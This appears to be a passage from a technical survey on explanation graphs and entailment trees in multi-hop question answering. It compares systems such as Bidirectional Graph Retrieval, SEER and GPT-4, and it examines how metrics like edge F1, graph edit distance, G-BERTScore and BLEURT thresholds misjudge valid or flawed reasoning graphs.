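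A comparison of the two search directions suggests that finding the gold sentences matters more for answering correctly than reproducing the gold graph. The forward search alone reproduced the graph for 28% of questions and the backward search for 57%, but the forward search found more of the gold sentences and led to more correct answers (69.7% against 67.6%). The reader still answered 37.5% of questions correctly when it received randomly selected sentences, which included only 13.3% of the gold sentences on average.

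Zhu and colleagues also tested language models with and without what they call a "reason graph", written as ordinary text. "Then" joined neighboring sentences in a chain, and "On the other hand" introduced another chain. InstructGPT, an OpenAI model from 2022, answered 12% of questions correctly without the graph and 45% with it. GPT-3 rose from 1% to 24%, and GLM, a model from Tsinghua University, rose from 4% to 7%.

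We can't tell from these gains how much the connecting words contributed, because the paper's text doesn't specify what the models received in the version without a graph. If they received all the candidate sentences, the graph also removed the irrelevant ones. If they received only the question, the graph also supplied the evidence. The paper is also inconsistent about the test setup, calling it "zero-shot" (without worked examples) in one place but describing all its language-model experiments as "few-shot" (with a few examples) in another.

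### Predicting the stance before or after the graph

Saha and colleagues tested both orders with ExplaGraphs, their dataset for stance prediction. In one, a model predicts the stance from the belief and the argument, and a second model then generates a graph to explain that stance. In the other, a model generates the graph first, and the stance model receives it along with the belief and the argument.

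| Arrangement | Correct stance |
|---|---|
| Stance first, graph afterwards | 87.2% |
| Graph first, drawn by BART | 68.5% |
| Graph first, drawn by T5 | 69.0% |
| Graph first, drawn by a model built for the task | 72.5% |
| Gold graph supplied | 91.0% |

BART is a language model similar to T5. The model built for the task learns to predict nodes and edges jointly, then ensures that the graph is connected and has no loops. All the graph-first versions did much worse than the stance-first one, but still better than guessing, which would score 50% because the test set is evenly split.

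The generated graphs were mostly poor. In the graph-first versions, only 6% to 13% of cases ended with both the correct stance and a graph that people judged correct. The fall in accuracy is a sign that the stance model relied on these poor graphs, because a model that ignored them should have stayed near 87%. Gold graphs helped a little, but they had an unfair advantage because annotators had drawn them to lead to the correct stance.

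Having the stance first did not clearly lead to better graphs. People accepted T5's graph in 10.5% of cases when the stance came first and 8.7% when the graph came first. But Saha and colleagues assessed a graph only if the stance was correct, and more stances were correct in the stance-first version. Among cases with a correct stance, people accepted about 12% of graphs in the stance-first version and 13% in the graph-first version.

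Averages like these show that the graphs influenced the answers overall, but not that any particular answer depended on its graph. The stance model still had the belief and the argument, so it could sometimes decide from them alone. Similarly, the T5 reader in ReasonGraphQA could answer without the evidence if it learned during its original training that Beijing is larger than New York. Putting the graph first allows the answer to depend on it but doesn't guarantee that it will.

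### Language models that plan first

Most of the models described so far date from 2021 to 2023, so their accuracy is a poor guide to what current models can do. Newer systems often use a language model to divide the question into smaller ones and arrange them as a graph. The nodes start as questions instead of evidence, and the graph becomes something like an explanation graph once the system fills in the answers.

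Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Answer*, describe a system of this type called Planner-Executor-Reasoner. One of their example questions asks for the number of campuses at the institution to which the Desert Studies Center belongs. The system handles it in three stages:

1. The planner writes two sub-questions: which institution the center belongs to, and how many campuses that institution has. The second contains a placeholder for the answer to the first.
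2. The executor answers the first sub-question with "California State University", puts this name into the second, and answers "23".
3. The reasoner receives the sub-questions and their answers as continuous text and gives the final answer, 23.

The edge between the two sub-questions affects what the system does. If the executor had answered "University of California", the next sub-question would have been about a different university. In Zhu and colleagues' reader, by contrast, the edges affect only the order of the sentences.

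The gold answer in this example is 12, so Liu and colleagues count 23 as an error. But California State University had 23 campuses for many years, so the gold answer seems wrong, unless 12 was a count of something else.

The connection between the steps and the final answer is looser, because the reasoner is a language model and no rule forces its answer to agree with the text it receives. Liu and colleagues used a stricter method to prepare their reference data. For questions like the one about campuses, they copied the answer to the last sub-question, and for questions about who lived longer, they used a program to calculate the lifespans from the dates. The question-answering system uses a language model for this stage because it has to handle many types of question.

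The executor can find sub-answers by searching documents, or it can draw on what the language model learned in training. In the second case, the graph may accurately show what the system relied on, but its "evidence" is the model's own statements, and a reader has no document to check them against.

A plan can also require information that the system cannot find. *PRoH* (2025) addresses this problem for knowledge hypergraphs, which are knowledge graphs whose edges can join more than two entities. Before writing the plan, the language model receives a sketch of the part of the hypergraph around the entities in the question. The system then converts the plan into a graph without loops, so that the sub-questions have a workable order.

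*G²-Reader* (2026), a system for documents that contain more than plain text, starts with a quick search and uses the results to write a graph of sub-questions. It answers the sub-questions in order, passing earlier answers to later steps. If it judges the evidence insufficient, it revises the graph by adding sub-questions, changing their connections or removing redundant ones.

Revision makes the final graph a less complete record of the system's search. For example, a system might answer a sub-question, use the result to decide what to look for next, and then remove the sub-question as redundant. That sub-question influenced the search but doesn't appear in the final graph, so an engineer would need the earlier versions to reconstruct what happened.

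### Producing the graph and the answer together

*MMAPG* (2025) answers questions that draw on several kinds of material, such as text and images, and its graph includes the answers. A language model repeatedly receives an overall plan and a summary of the graph so far, then selects the next node to add, which can be a question, a retrieval step, an answer, or a node that ends the process. It also selects which existing nodes the new one should connect to.

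When the model adds an answer node, a reasoning module receives an instruction and the nodes connected to the answer node, then writes the answer. In the example of the two cities, if the answer node were connected only to E1 and E2, the module would receive Beijing's population but not New York's. The edges therefore control what the module receives from the graph, although the module can still use what the language model learned in training.

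MMAPG builds its graph over many rounds. A language model can also write the whole graph and the answer in one continuous output, much as it does with chain of thought. Each part of that output can depend only on what came before it, so the written graph can influence the answer only if it comes first.

Even when a model writes the graph before the answer, it processes the question before writing the first node, and that processing may already favor an answer. In the example of the two cities, the processing might favor Beijing from the start, leading the model to select the four sentences that support this answer and then write "Beijing". The graph would then be a justification for an answer that was effectively already settled.

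## How a graph is scored against a gold graph

All the measures in this section compare a system's graph with a gold graph, so they measure agreement. They differ in which parts of the graph they compare and in how much credit they give for a near miss. These choices can reverse the ranking of two graphs, as the question about the two cities shows. Its gold graph is:

- Q → E1 → E2 → A
- Q → E3 → E4 → A

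Prediction 1, the incomplete graph, leaves out E3, the sentence that identifies New York as the largest city in the United States:

- Q → E1 → E2 → A
- Q → E4 → A

Prediction 2, the Los Angeles graph, has E6 in place of New York's population. E6 is the statement that Los Angeles has about 3.9 million inhabitants:

- Q → E1 → E2 → A
- Q → E3 → E6 → A

Both graphs come with the correct answer, Beijing. The incomplete graph compares the right cities, and most readers could supply the missing fact. The Los Angeles graph compares Beijing with the wrong city, and its answer is right only because Beijing is larger than either American city.

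### Counting shared evidence and edges

The simplest approach treats the evidence as an unordered set of sentences and counts how many the two graphs share:

- precision = shared sentences ÷ sentences in the system's graph
- recall = shared sentences ÷ sentences in the gold graph
- F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Precision falls when a system adds irrelevant sentences, and recall falls when it misses gold ones. F1 combines the two and is low if either is low. The incomplete graph has three of the four gold sentences and no others, so its precision is 1, its recall is 0.75 and its F1 is 0.86. The Los Angeles graph has four sentences, three of them gold, so all three scores are 0.75.

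Precision and recall can differ widely. Zhu and colleagues tested an earlier retrieval method, GRR, on ReasonGraphQA and measured a precision of 99.4% and a recall of 60.1%. Almost every sentence GRR selected was in the gold graph, but it missed about two in five of the gold graph's sentences. Zhu and colleagues explain that such methods follow one chain and overlook relevant sentences on the others.

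Evidence F1 ignores the edges. If a system attached New York's population to the sentence about Beijing and Beijing's population to the sentence about New York, its evidence F1 would still be 1. Applying the same formulas to edges catches this error. The incomplete graph has five edges, four of which are among the six in the gold graph, so its edge F1 is 0.73. The Los Angeles graph has six edges and also shares four with the gold graph, so its edge F1 is 0.67. Its one wrong sentence makes two edges wrong, the one leading into it and the one leading out.

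These figures include the edges to the answer. Without those edges, the incomplete graph scores 0.57 and the Los Angeles graph 0.75, so the ranking reverses. Edge F1 is therefore hard to interpret unless a paper states which edges it counts. Edge F1 also gives every edge the same weight, whether or not the argument depends on it.

Jansen and Ustalov (2019), in *TextGraphs 2019 Shared Task on Multi-Hop Inference for Explanation Regeneration*, scored ranked lists instead of sets. In their competition, systems received a WorldTree question with its correct answer and ranked about 4,950 facts, placing those most likely to be in the gold explanation at the top. The score for a question with n gold facts is its average precision:

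average precision = (1 ÷ n) × the sum, for k = 1 to n, of (k ÷ rank of the k-th gold fact)

One question asks which process turned an ice cube in the sun into water, and its gold explanation has 11 facts. A simple word-matching system ranked three of them in its top 20, at positions 1, 7 and 18, and the last at position 3,956. The system's average precision on this question was (1/1 + 2/7 + 3/18 + … + 11/3,956) ÷ 11, or 0.149. The fact ranked first, "melting is a kind of process", contributes more than half of that score, though it would explain very little on its own.

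The best system in the competition had a mean average precision of 0.56. This measure also ignores edges, but that matters little in WorldTree, where the words that sentences share determine the edges.

### Comparing whole graphs

Zhu and colleagues use three measures that take the arrangement of the graph into account:

- Graph Matching (GM) is 1 if the two graphs have exactly the same edges, and 0 otherwise.
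- Graph Structure (GS) is 1 if the two graphs have the same shape, whatever their nodes contain, and 0 otherwise.
- Graph edit distance (GED) is the smallest number of additions, deletions and replacements of nodes and edges that turns the system's graph into the gold graph.

Papers usually report GM and GS as the percentage of questions that score 1. GM gives no partial credit, so a graph with one wrong edge scores 0, the same as a graph with nothing right. GS can give full credit to irrelevant sentences. For the question about Beijing and New York, four sentences about the populations of Paris and Rome would score 1 if they were arranged in two chains.

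GED distinguishes small differences from large ones, and lower is better. The incomplete graph needs four edits: delete the edge from Q to E4, add the node E3, and add the edges from Q to E3 and from E3 to E4. The Los Angeles graph needs only one edit, replacing E6 with E4, because the edges can stay where they are.

| Measure | Incomplete graph | Los Angeles graph |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence F1 | 0.86 | 0.75 |
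| Edge F1, including edges to the answer | 0.73 | 0.67 |
| GM | 0 | 0 |
| GS | 0 | 1 |
| GED | 4 | 1 |

The Los Angeles graph gets better GS and GED scores, even though its comparison is about the wrong city. GED measures how much of the diagram has to change, which may not match how much the errors weaken the argument. A sentence about the wrong city counts as one edit, and so would a completely irrelevant sentence. Omitting a sentence from the middle of a chain counts as four edits, even if any reader could infer it.

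GED also tends to be higher for larger graphs, because they have more parts that can be wrong. ExplaGraphs (Saha et al.) corrects for this by dividing GED by an upper bound, which gives a score between 0 and 1. One possible bound is the number of edits needed to delete the system's graph and build the gold graph from nothing. That would take 22 edits for the incomplete graph and 24 for the Los Angeles graph, so their scores would be 0.18 and 0.04, and the Los Angeles graph would still have the better score.

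### Matching statements that differ in wording

In ReasonGraphQA, systems select sentences from a given collection, so a program can easily tell whether two nodes are the same. In R4C and ExplaGraphs, people and systems write the statements themselves, so two graphs can express the same fact in different words. The measures for these datasets therefore give partial credit for similar statements.

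For R4C, whose explanations are sets of triples, Inoue and colleagues first score how similar two triples are:

similarity of two triples = (similarity of first entities + similarity of relations + similarity of second entities) ÷ 3

They then pair the system's triples with those in a gold explanation, using each triple at most once, and choose the pairing with the highest total similarity, c. This total takes the place of the number of shared items:

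- precision = c ÷ number of triples in the system's explanation
- recall = c ÷ number of triples in the gold explanation

In their example, the system's explanation has three triples and the gold explanation has five. The best pairing has similarities of 0.1, 1.0 and 0.8, which sum to c = 1.9. Precision is 1.9 ÷ 3, or 0.63; recall is 1.9 ÷ 5, or 0.38; and F1 is 0.475.

R4C has three gold explanations for each question and scores a system against the one with the highest c. As written, this rule can lower a system's F1, because a longer gold explanation offers more triples to match. Suppose a system's two triples get a c of 1.8 against a gold explanation with two triples and 1.9 against one with five. The rule selects the longer explanation, which gives an F1 of 0.54, although the shorter one would have given 0.90.

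Inoue and colleagues measure the similarity between phrases by spelling. They use Levenshtein distance, the number of characters that must be inserted, deleted or changed to turn one phrase into another, and adjust it for length. If the adjustment divides by the length of the longer phrase, "is in" and "is located in" have a similarity of 0.38, while "is a member of" and "is not a member of" have a similarity of 0.78.

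To measure human performance, Inoue and colleagues had qualified workers write new explanations for 100 questions. The workers' F1 was 69.0 (out of 100) with one gold explanation, 73.2 with two and 75.6 with three. When entities and relations were scored separately, the additional gold explanations raised the relation score by 14.5 points and the entity score by 8.0, which suggests that people name entities more consistently than they describe the links between them. A fourth gold explanation might well have raised the score again.

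A simple program that extracted the main verb and a neighboring phrase from each marked sentence scored 55.4. A system that scored 70 on R4C would be close to human performance, even though 70 is 30 points below a perfect score.

ExplaGraphs uses a similar method called G-BERTScore. Saha and colleagues treat every edge as a short sentence, such as "factory farming causes food", and find the best pairing between the edges of the two graphs. They score each pair with BERTScore, which uses a language model to compare words in context and so can recognize some paraphrases. They then calculate precision, recall and F1 from the total, and use the better result when a question has two gold graphs. (Two other ExplaGraphs measures, a learned judgment of the graph's meaning and a test of each edge's importance, don't compare edges with a gold graph.)

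Saha and colleagues compare a graph with the gold graphs only if the system predicted the correct stance and the graph follows the dataset's structural rules. A case that fails either check gets the worst possible GED, 1, and presumably a G-BERTScore of 0. The averages therefore reflect both how often a system passes these checks and how well its graphs match the gold graphs.

| Source of the graph | Passed both checks | G-BERTScore, all cases | GED, all cases | Judged correct by people |
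|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators | 91.0% | 71.1 | 0.38 | 80.3% |
| T5, stance first | 38.7% | 33.6 | 0.71 | 10.5% |

If failed cases count as 0, the average G-BERTScore among graphs that passed was about 78 for annotators and 87 for T5, even though the annotators' graphs appear to match much better overall. People judged about 88% of the annotators' passing graphs to be correct, but only 27% of T5's. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because T5 may have passed mainly on easy cases. Still, closely matching a gold graph clearly wasn't enough to make T5's graphs correct. A graph can contain most of the gold edges and still have one crucial relation wrong.

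### Scoring entailment trees

A system that builds an entailment tree writes its own intermediate conclusions and numbers them in its own order, so the conclusion it labels "int1" may correspond to "int2" in the gold tree. Dalvi and colleagues therefore align the two trees before scoring them.

For each intermediate conclusion, they collect the leaves beneath it, meaning the original facts that it ultimately depends on. They then compare the leaves of each predicted conclusion with those of each gold conclusion:

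Jaccard similarity = leaves under both conclusions ÷ leaves under at least one of them

They align each predicted conclusion with the gold conclusion that has the highest similarity, or with a blank one if it shares no leaves with any. The wording plays no part at this stage, so a false conclusion drawn from the right facts still finds its counterpart. Four scores follow:

- **Leaves:** F1 over the original facts that the tree uses.
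- **Steps:** F1 over the inference steps. A step counts as correct only if it has exactly the same premises as the gold step, after alignment.
- **Intermediates:** F1 over the intermediate conclusions. A conclusion counts as correct if its wording is close enough to that of its gold counterpart.
- **Overall:** 1 if the leaves, steps and intermediates are all perfect, and 0 otherwise.

Dalvi and colleagues use BLEURT, a model trained to rate how similar two sentences are in meaning, to compare wording, and accept a conclusion if it scores above 0.28. On 300 examples scored by hand, they report a sensitivity of 0.88 and a specificity of 0.80, so about one correct conclusion in eight is rejected and one wrong conclusion in five is accepted. If these errors were independent, a tree with two correct intermediate conclusions would have both accepted about 77% of the time.

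The two predictions for the cities can be turned into trees. The gold tree has three steps, one for each city's population and one for the comparison. The tree for the incomplete graph has two steps. The step for Beijing is correct, but the second step combines that conclusion directly with E4. With one correct step out of two predicted and three in the gold tree, its step F1 is 0.40.

In the Los Angeles tree, E3 and E6 lead to the false conclusion that the largest city in the United States has 3.9 million inhabitants. This conclusion and its gold counterpart share one leaf, E3, out of three in total, so their Jaccard similarity is 1/3. That is enough to align them, because the other gold conclusion shares no leaves with the false one. The step that produced the false conclusion counts as wrong because E6 is not a gold premise. The final step counts as correct because the alignment gives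 its premises the right labels, even though one of them is false. The tree therefore has a step F1 of 0.67. BLEURT might also score the false conclusion as correct, since it differs from the gold one only in the number. Both trees score 0 overall.

Only the gold tree earns full marks, so a system could lose credit for building a good tree from an equivalent fact. To avoid this, Dalvi and colleagues remove sentences that closely resemble the gold ones when systems have to search a whole corpus.

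### Scores on ReasonGraphQA

The choice of measure affects which system looks best in Zhu and colleagues' results:

| | Evidence F1 | GM | GS | GED |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bidirectional Graph Retrieval | 91.8 | 56.7 | 58.5 | 4.70 |
| InstructGPT | 71.9 | 35.9 | 54.8 | 1.18 |
| People | 98.1 | 92.2 | 93.2 | 0.18 |

Bidirectional Graph Retrieval, Zhu and colleagues' own system, found more of the right evidence than InstructGPT and reproduced the gold graph much more often, but its graphs needed four times as many edits on average. People did far better than both systems, so ambiguous gold graphs can't be the main reason for the low scores.

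This is partly because InstructGPT often produced graphs with the right shape but the wrong content. Its GS is 19 percentage points higher than its GM, compared with 2 points for Bidirectional Graph Retrieval. Like the Los Angeles graph, a graph that is correct only in shape scores 0 on GM but may need only one edit.

The larger part is that a minority of very bad graphs dominates Bidirectional Graph Retrieval's average. An appendix to the paper divides the test questions by the type of gold graph:

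| Gold graph | Questions | Evidence F1 | GM | GED |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One chain, one step | 248 | 87.4 | 73.8 | 0.67 |
| Several chains, one step each | 135 | 85.4 | 49.6 | 1.40 |
| One chain, several steps | 572 | 92.3 | 70.5 | 0.68 |
| Several chains, several steps | 514 | 95.1 | 34.8 | 13.13 |

Questions whose graphs have several chains and several steps, like the one about the two cities, make up 35% of the test set but account for about 90% of all the edits. On the other questions, the system's graphs needed fewer than one edit on average, so its overall average of 4.70 edits doesn't describe either group well.

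The system also had its highest evidence F1 on the graphs with several chains and several steps, but only about a third of its graphs of this type were perfect, and the rest needed about 20 edits each on average. Since it found nearly all the right sentences and added few wrong ones, most of those edits must be to the edges. Zhu and colleagues report that it did not reproduce the gold graph for any question that asks for a count.

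The appendix's GED figures for the combined system average 5.10 when weighted by the number of questions, but the average in the main results is 4.70. The appendix's figures for the forward and backward searches agree with the main results, so one of the figures for the combined system is probably wrong. Complex graphs account for about nine-tenths of the edits with either average.

Combining the two searches improved the evidence more than the graphs. Compared with the backward search alone, it raised evidence F1 from 85.7 to 91.8 but GM by only 0.1 percentage points, or about two questions. GED became slightly worse, rising from 4.64 to 4.70. Someone who looked only at evidence F1 would overestimate how much better the system had become at building explanation graphs.

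### Scores on EntailmentBank

Dalvi and colleagues set three tasks of increasing difficulty. In Task 1, the system receives exactly the facts in the gold tree and has to arrange them. Task 2 adds irrelevant sentences, and Task 3 requires the system to find the facts in a corpus. Their EntailmentWriter models from 2021 had these scores:

| | Leaf F1 | Step F1 | Intermediate F1 | Perfect trees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
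| Task 1 | 99.0 | 51.5 | 71.2 | 35.3% |
| Task 2 | 89.1 | 41.4 | 66.2 | 25.6% |
| Task 3 | 39.9 | 7.4 | 35.9 | 2.9% |

The leaf score for Task 1 is almost meaningless, because a system that uses every sentence it receives scores 100. The more informative step scores show that selecting the right facts was much easier than combining them as the annotators did.

Even the share of perfect trees overstates how well the models handled multi-step reasoning. In Task 2, 79.3% of the trees were perfect when the gold tree had one step, 17.9% when it had two, and none when it had six or more. These figures imply that 69 of the 87 perfect trees had only one step. In such a tree, the facts lead directly to a conclusion the model already has, so the model only needs to pick the right facts. When the gold tree had two or more steps, 18 of the 253 predicted trees (7%) were perfect.

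Later systems improved most on Task 3, where finding facts had been the main obstacle. *Entailment Tree Explanations via Iterative Retrieval-Generation Reasoner* (Ribeiro, Wang and colleagues, 2022) describes IRGR, a system that searches again before each new step, using the previous step as part of its query. In its initial search, it also uses the facts it has found to look for more. IRGR produced 11.5% perfect trees, compared with 8.2% without the repeated searches and 3.2% without either method.

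Chen, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *SEER*, compared these systems with their own and with GPT-4. The table gives the share of perfect trees, with Dalvi and colleagues' figures for EntailmentWriter:

| System | Year | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EntailmentWriter | 2021 | 35.3% | 25.6% | 2.9% |
| IRGR | 2022 | 32.4% | 21.8% | 11.5% |
| NLProofS | 2022 | 38.9% | 33.3% | 6.9% |
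| GPT-4, best of three prompting methods | 2024 | not reported | not reported | 11.0% |
| SEER | 2024 | 40.6% | 34.7% | 12.9% |

The test set has 340 questions, so SEER's lead over GPT-4 is about six trees. SEER is based on T5-large, a far smaller model than GPT-4. The comparison is weak evidence about current language models, because Chen and colleagues used a version of GPT-4 from November 2023.

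SEER had an advantage over GPT-4 because it was trained directly on agreement with the gold trees. Chen and colleagues used reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its own attempts. A step earned 1 point if it matched the gold tree under Dalvi and colleagues' alignment method. It lost half a point if the model's final tree didn't use it, and a full point if the final tree used it but it didn't match the gold tree. A valid step would therefore lose a point if the annotators had arranged the argument differently. This training raised the share of perfect trees on Task 3 from 9.1% to 12.9%, but the gain could reflect better reasoning, closer imitation of the annotators' habits, or both.

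SEER has since been surpassed. *Natural Logic at the Core* (Shi, Ding and colleagues, 2025) reports significant improvements over earlier systems on EntailmentBank. It replaces fixed rewards like SEER's with rewards based on natural logic, a method of checking inferences directly from the wording of sentences. For example, "sunflower" implies "flower", but not the reverse.

Gupta (2026), in *From Sentences to Proof Trees*, tested a range of prompts with several language models and also trained models specifically to write proof trees. The trained model outperformed every prompting strategy on several measures of structure and meaning. One would expect this if part of the task is learning how finely the annotators divided their arguments, since a model can learn this more easily from hundreds of gold trees than from a prompt.

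A system can also answer most questions correctly and still get a low agreement score. Chen and colleagues tested GPT-4 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, using reference graphs from a benchmark called STREET. GPT-4 answered 94% of the problems correctly, but at most 10% of its graphs matched the reference exactly. SEER matched slightly more graphs, 13.4%, but answered only 21.4% of the problems correctly. GPT-4 therefore gave the right answer with a graph that didn't match the reference on at least 84% of the problems. The exact-match score doesn't distinguish a faulty solution from a sound one that the annotators didn't write down.

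## Where the score misjudges the graph

Someone has to read the low-scoring graphs to learn how often their arguments are sound. Dalvi and colleagues did this for EntailmentBank and found that some low-scoring trees were valid. These had usually scored badly because the model combined the right facts differently from the annotators.

### Good graphs with low scores

In the simplest case, the gold tree combines three premises in one step and the model's tree combines them in two:

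```
gold tree:     sent1 & sent2 & sent3 -> hypot
model's tree:  sent1 & sent2 -> int1; int1 & sent3 -> hypot
```

Both trees use the same facts to reach the same conclusion, and the model's tree shows more of the reasoning. Its leaf F1 is 100%, but its step F1 is 0% because neither of its steps has the same premises as the gold step.

The same thing happened with the question about melting chocolate, where a model built a valid tree from the six gold facts but arranged them differently, and its step F1 was 0%. Six facts can be combined two at a time in 945 ways. Most make no sense, but the gold tree records only one of the valid ones.

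To estimate the size of the problem, Dalvi and colleagues rated 50 randomly chosen trees from Task 1, in which the system receives exactly the gold facts. They judged 58% of the trees entirely correct, while the automatic score was 35.6%. The automatic score can't come from the same 50 trees, because 35.6% of 50 is not a whole number. With so few trees, the 58% could also be off by 14 percentage points in either direction. If the sample came from the development set, like the rest of the error analysis, the comparable automatic score is 42.8%, and the gap shrinks from 22 points to 15. The automatic score was probably too low, but it's hard to say by how much.

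Most low scores were justified. Of 50 trees scored as imperfect, only about a quarter were valid. About half used a wrong fact or missed a necessary one. For example, a tree explaining why mosquitoes move toward carbon dioxide omitted the fact that mosquitoes eat animal blood, so it couldn't establish that animals are food for them. In about a fifth of the trees, the facts were right but the steps were invalid. Of 100 individual steps from imperfect trees, 30 were correct and 13 were nearly correct.

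### Relevant facts that the gold explanation leaves out

A system can also build a good explanation from facts that aren't in the gold explanation. One WorldTree question asks what will most likely happen when people clear trees from the land, and the answer is soil erosion. The gold explanation is that trees are plants, plants have roots, roots inhibit erosion, and removing an inhibitor lets a process happen. A model's explanation was that tree roots decrease soil erosion and that erosion increases with deforestation. It scored zero because the two explanations have no facts in common.

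*On the Challenges of Evaluating Compositional Explanations in Multi-Hop Inference* (Jansen, Smith and colleagues, 2021) measured how common such cases are in the second version of WorldTree, which has about 4,400 questions and 9,000 facts. Rating every fact for every question would have taken about 40 million judgments, so two language models each selected the 20 most promising facts per question, and the researchers added any gold facts that both models had missed. This left an average of 29 facts to rate per question, or about 126,000 judgments in total.

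Three science teachers with 8 to 20 years of experience rated the facts, with two teachers per question. They gave a fact a 3 if it was central to the question, a 2 if it was important, a 1 if it only added detail, and a 0 if it was irrelevant. The teachers considered 98.5% of the gold facts relevant. They also found 80,600 relevant facts that were missing from the gold explanations, or about 18 per question, compared with about 6 facts in the average gold explanation. More than half of the missing facts were important or central.

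These counts are on the high side because Jansen and colleagues averaged the two teachers' ratings and rounded up. A fact counted as relevant even if one teacher called it irrelevant and the other called it extra detail. The teachers gave the same rating 61% of the time, and their agreement was 0.46 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Still, the gold explanations clearly leave out much that a good explanation could use.

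The new ratings changed which system looked best at ranking facts. Measured against the gold explanations, TFR-BERT had the lowest mean average precision of three models, at 0.49, and RoBERTa had the highest, at 0.57. When every fact the teachers rated important or central counted as correct, TFR-BERT came first with 0.63 and RoBERTa had 0.61. When extra details also counted, TFR-BERT was last again. The comparison may favor either model, because Jansen and colleagues trained TFR-BERT on the teachers' ratings and used RoBERTa to help choose which facts the teachers rated.

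A list of relevant facts can still have a gap in the argument, so Jansen and colleagues also assessed whole explanations for completeness. The automatic measure counted an explanation as complete if it included every gold fact that the teachers had rated important or central. People counted it as complete if its facts led from the question to the answer without a significant gap. Three systems produced explanations of about eight facts each for 50 questions:

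| System | Complete, automatic measure | Complete, according to people | Underestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| TFR-BERT (returns the top-ranked facts) | 36% | 72% | 36 points |
| T5 (writes the explanation) | 10% | 44% | 34 points |
| Schema model (fills in templates with facts) | 21% | 44% | 23 points |

The schema model scored twice as high as T5 on the automatic measure, but people found no difference. The same happened with a combined score for relevance and completeness, which rose from 0.33 to 0.57 for the schema model and from 0.17 to 0.57 for T5. Fifty questions are too few to show that the systems are equally good, but enough to cast doubt on the automatic ranking. One of the paper's authors made the initial judgments of completeness, and a teacher agreed with 89% of them.

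The automatic scores were low partly because the 126,000 ratings did not cover every fact. About two of the eight facts in a typical explanation had no rating, so the automatic measure counted them as irrelevant until someone read them.

Replacing gold explanations with ratings of single facts creates a different problem. A 2021 competition scored systems this way. The forum user mdda (2021) objected in *Evaluation Criteria* that competitors would do best by guessing how the experts had rated each statement rather than by building a connected explanation. Jansen replied that he had not yet found a way to measure both relevance and completeness exhaustively in one dataset. In earlier competitions, he had found that 10–20% of the time, systems retrieved highly relevant facts that weren't marked as gold.

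### More than one gold explanation

One remedy is to collect several gold explanations for each question. Inoue and colleagues found that using three gold explanations instead of one in R4C raised the average F1 of human-written explanations from 69.0 to 75.6. Since competent people wrote these explanations, much of the increase corrects scores that had been too low.

The second gold explanation added 4.2 points and the third added 2.4. If each further one added a little over half as much as the one before, the score would level off at about 79. R4C compares phrases by their spelling, and if the rest of the gap comes from that comparison, more gold explanations can't close it. Adding gold explanations also gives bad explanations more chances to match. Inoue and colleagues report the effect of extra gold explanations only when the explanations being scored were written by humans, so their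 results don't show whether the score became better at distinguishing good explanations from bad ones.

Collecting alternative explanations works best when the explanations are short, like those in R4C, but even two-fact explanations vary a good deal. Jhamtani and Clark's crowd workers accepted an average of 2.6 of the ten candidate chains for each question. Jansen and colleagues think collecting enough alternatives is probably impractical for explanations longer than two or three facts, because longer explanations allow many more valid arguments.

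### Bad graphs with high scores

Scores that allow for different wording can also accept conclusions that are false or add nothing new. EntailmentBank's similarity threshold, for example, lets through about one in five wrong conclusions. Dalvi and colleagues found that in 41% of the faulty steps they classified, the model repeated a premise instead of inferring something new.

In the example of the two cities, a model might combine E3 and E4 in a step whose conclusion just repeats E4, "New York has 8.51 million inhabitants." The gold conclusion is "The largest city in the United States has 8.51 million inhabitants." The step has the right premises and the two sentences are similar, so the tree could get a perfect score even though its conclusion adds nothing to E4. A higher similarity threshold would reject more of these repetitions, but also more correct conclusions that are worded differently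 from the gold ones.

For ExplaGraphs, Saha and colleagues tried to judge a graph's meaning without comparing it to a gold graph. They trained RoBERTa to read a belief and a graph and decide whether the graph supports the belief, counters it or is incorrect. The training data combined the crowd workers' checks with incorrect graphs that a program made by randomly adding, removing or replacing edges. RoBERTa's label matched the human one for 68% of the generated graphs.

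| Source of the graph | Accepted by the learned score | Accepted by people |
|---|---|---|
| BART, graph first | 11.2% | 5.7% |
| BART, stance first | 13.0% | 8.5% |
| T5, graph first | 13.5% | 8.7% |
| T5, stance first | 19.0% | 10.5% |
| Model built for the task | 20.0% | 12.5% |
| Annotators | 83.5% | 80.3% |

The learned score ranks the systems in the same order as people do, but it accepts 1.5 to 2 times as many of their graphs. It is also a poor guide to any single graph. People accepted only about 26% of the generated graphs that passed the structural checks, so a program that rejected every graph would have agreed with them about 74% of the time. That is better than the score's 68% agreement, if that figure refers to accepting or rejecting a graph. One likely reason is that random edits mostly produce obvious nonsense, whereas language models make subtler mistakes, such as joining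 two sensible concepts by the wrong relation.

Saha and colleagues also used a learned measure of whether each edge matters, removing one edge at a time and checking whether a RoBERTa model became less confident in the correct stance. By this test, only about half the edges matter even in the annotators' graphs. Some of the rest may be superfluous, but the model also receives the belief and the argument, so its confidence may not depend on an edge that a reader would need.

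### Checking the steps directly

A program can check whether each conclusion in a graph follows from its premises, instead of comparing the graph with a gold graph. This check would catch the error in the Los Angeles graph. The premises are that New York is the largest American city and that Los Angeles has 3.9 million inhabitants, and it doesn't follow that the largest city has 3.9 million. This check would not catch a misprint in New York's population, so a full test of validity also has to check the evidence against a reliable source.

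The checker that needs the least computation is an entailment model, a small language model trained to detect whether one text follows from another. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) used one to look for unsupported claims in 390 answers meant to be based on a given text. When the model compared texts in pairs, it found 64% of the defects. When a program assembled its outputs into a graph and looked for patterns, the share rose to 92.7%, compared with 91.5% for a large language model. Using the graph also produced about a quarter fewer false alarms. But the method failed on tasks that involve paraphrase, because the entailment model classified reworded claims as unsupported.

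A large language model used as a judge handles paraphrase better and needs little setup. *Dissecting Logical Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) gives the judge the premises and conclusion of one step and asks, "Do the premises entail the conclusion?" It uses a separate prompt to check whether the step is a single inference or several. But the judge may accept a step because its conclusion sounds true, a confusion that *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025) examines. For example, a judge might accept that some pines are evergreens because all pines are trees and all evergreens are trees. The conclusion is true, but it doesn't follow from the premises.

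In *Reference-Free Evaluation of Reasoning in Open-Ended Question Answering*, Kohli, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested judges on 916 steps from solutions to Olympiad mathematics problems and 305 steps from a language model's reasoning about 40 real urology cases. Two physicians labeled the clinical steps, and any step that was wrong, inconclusive or only partly true counted as bad.

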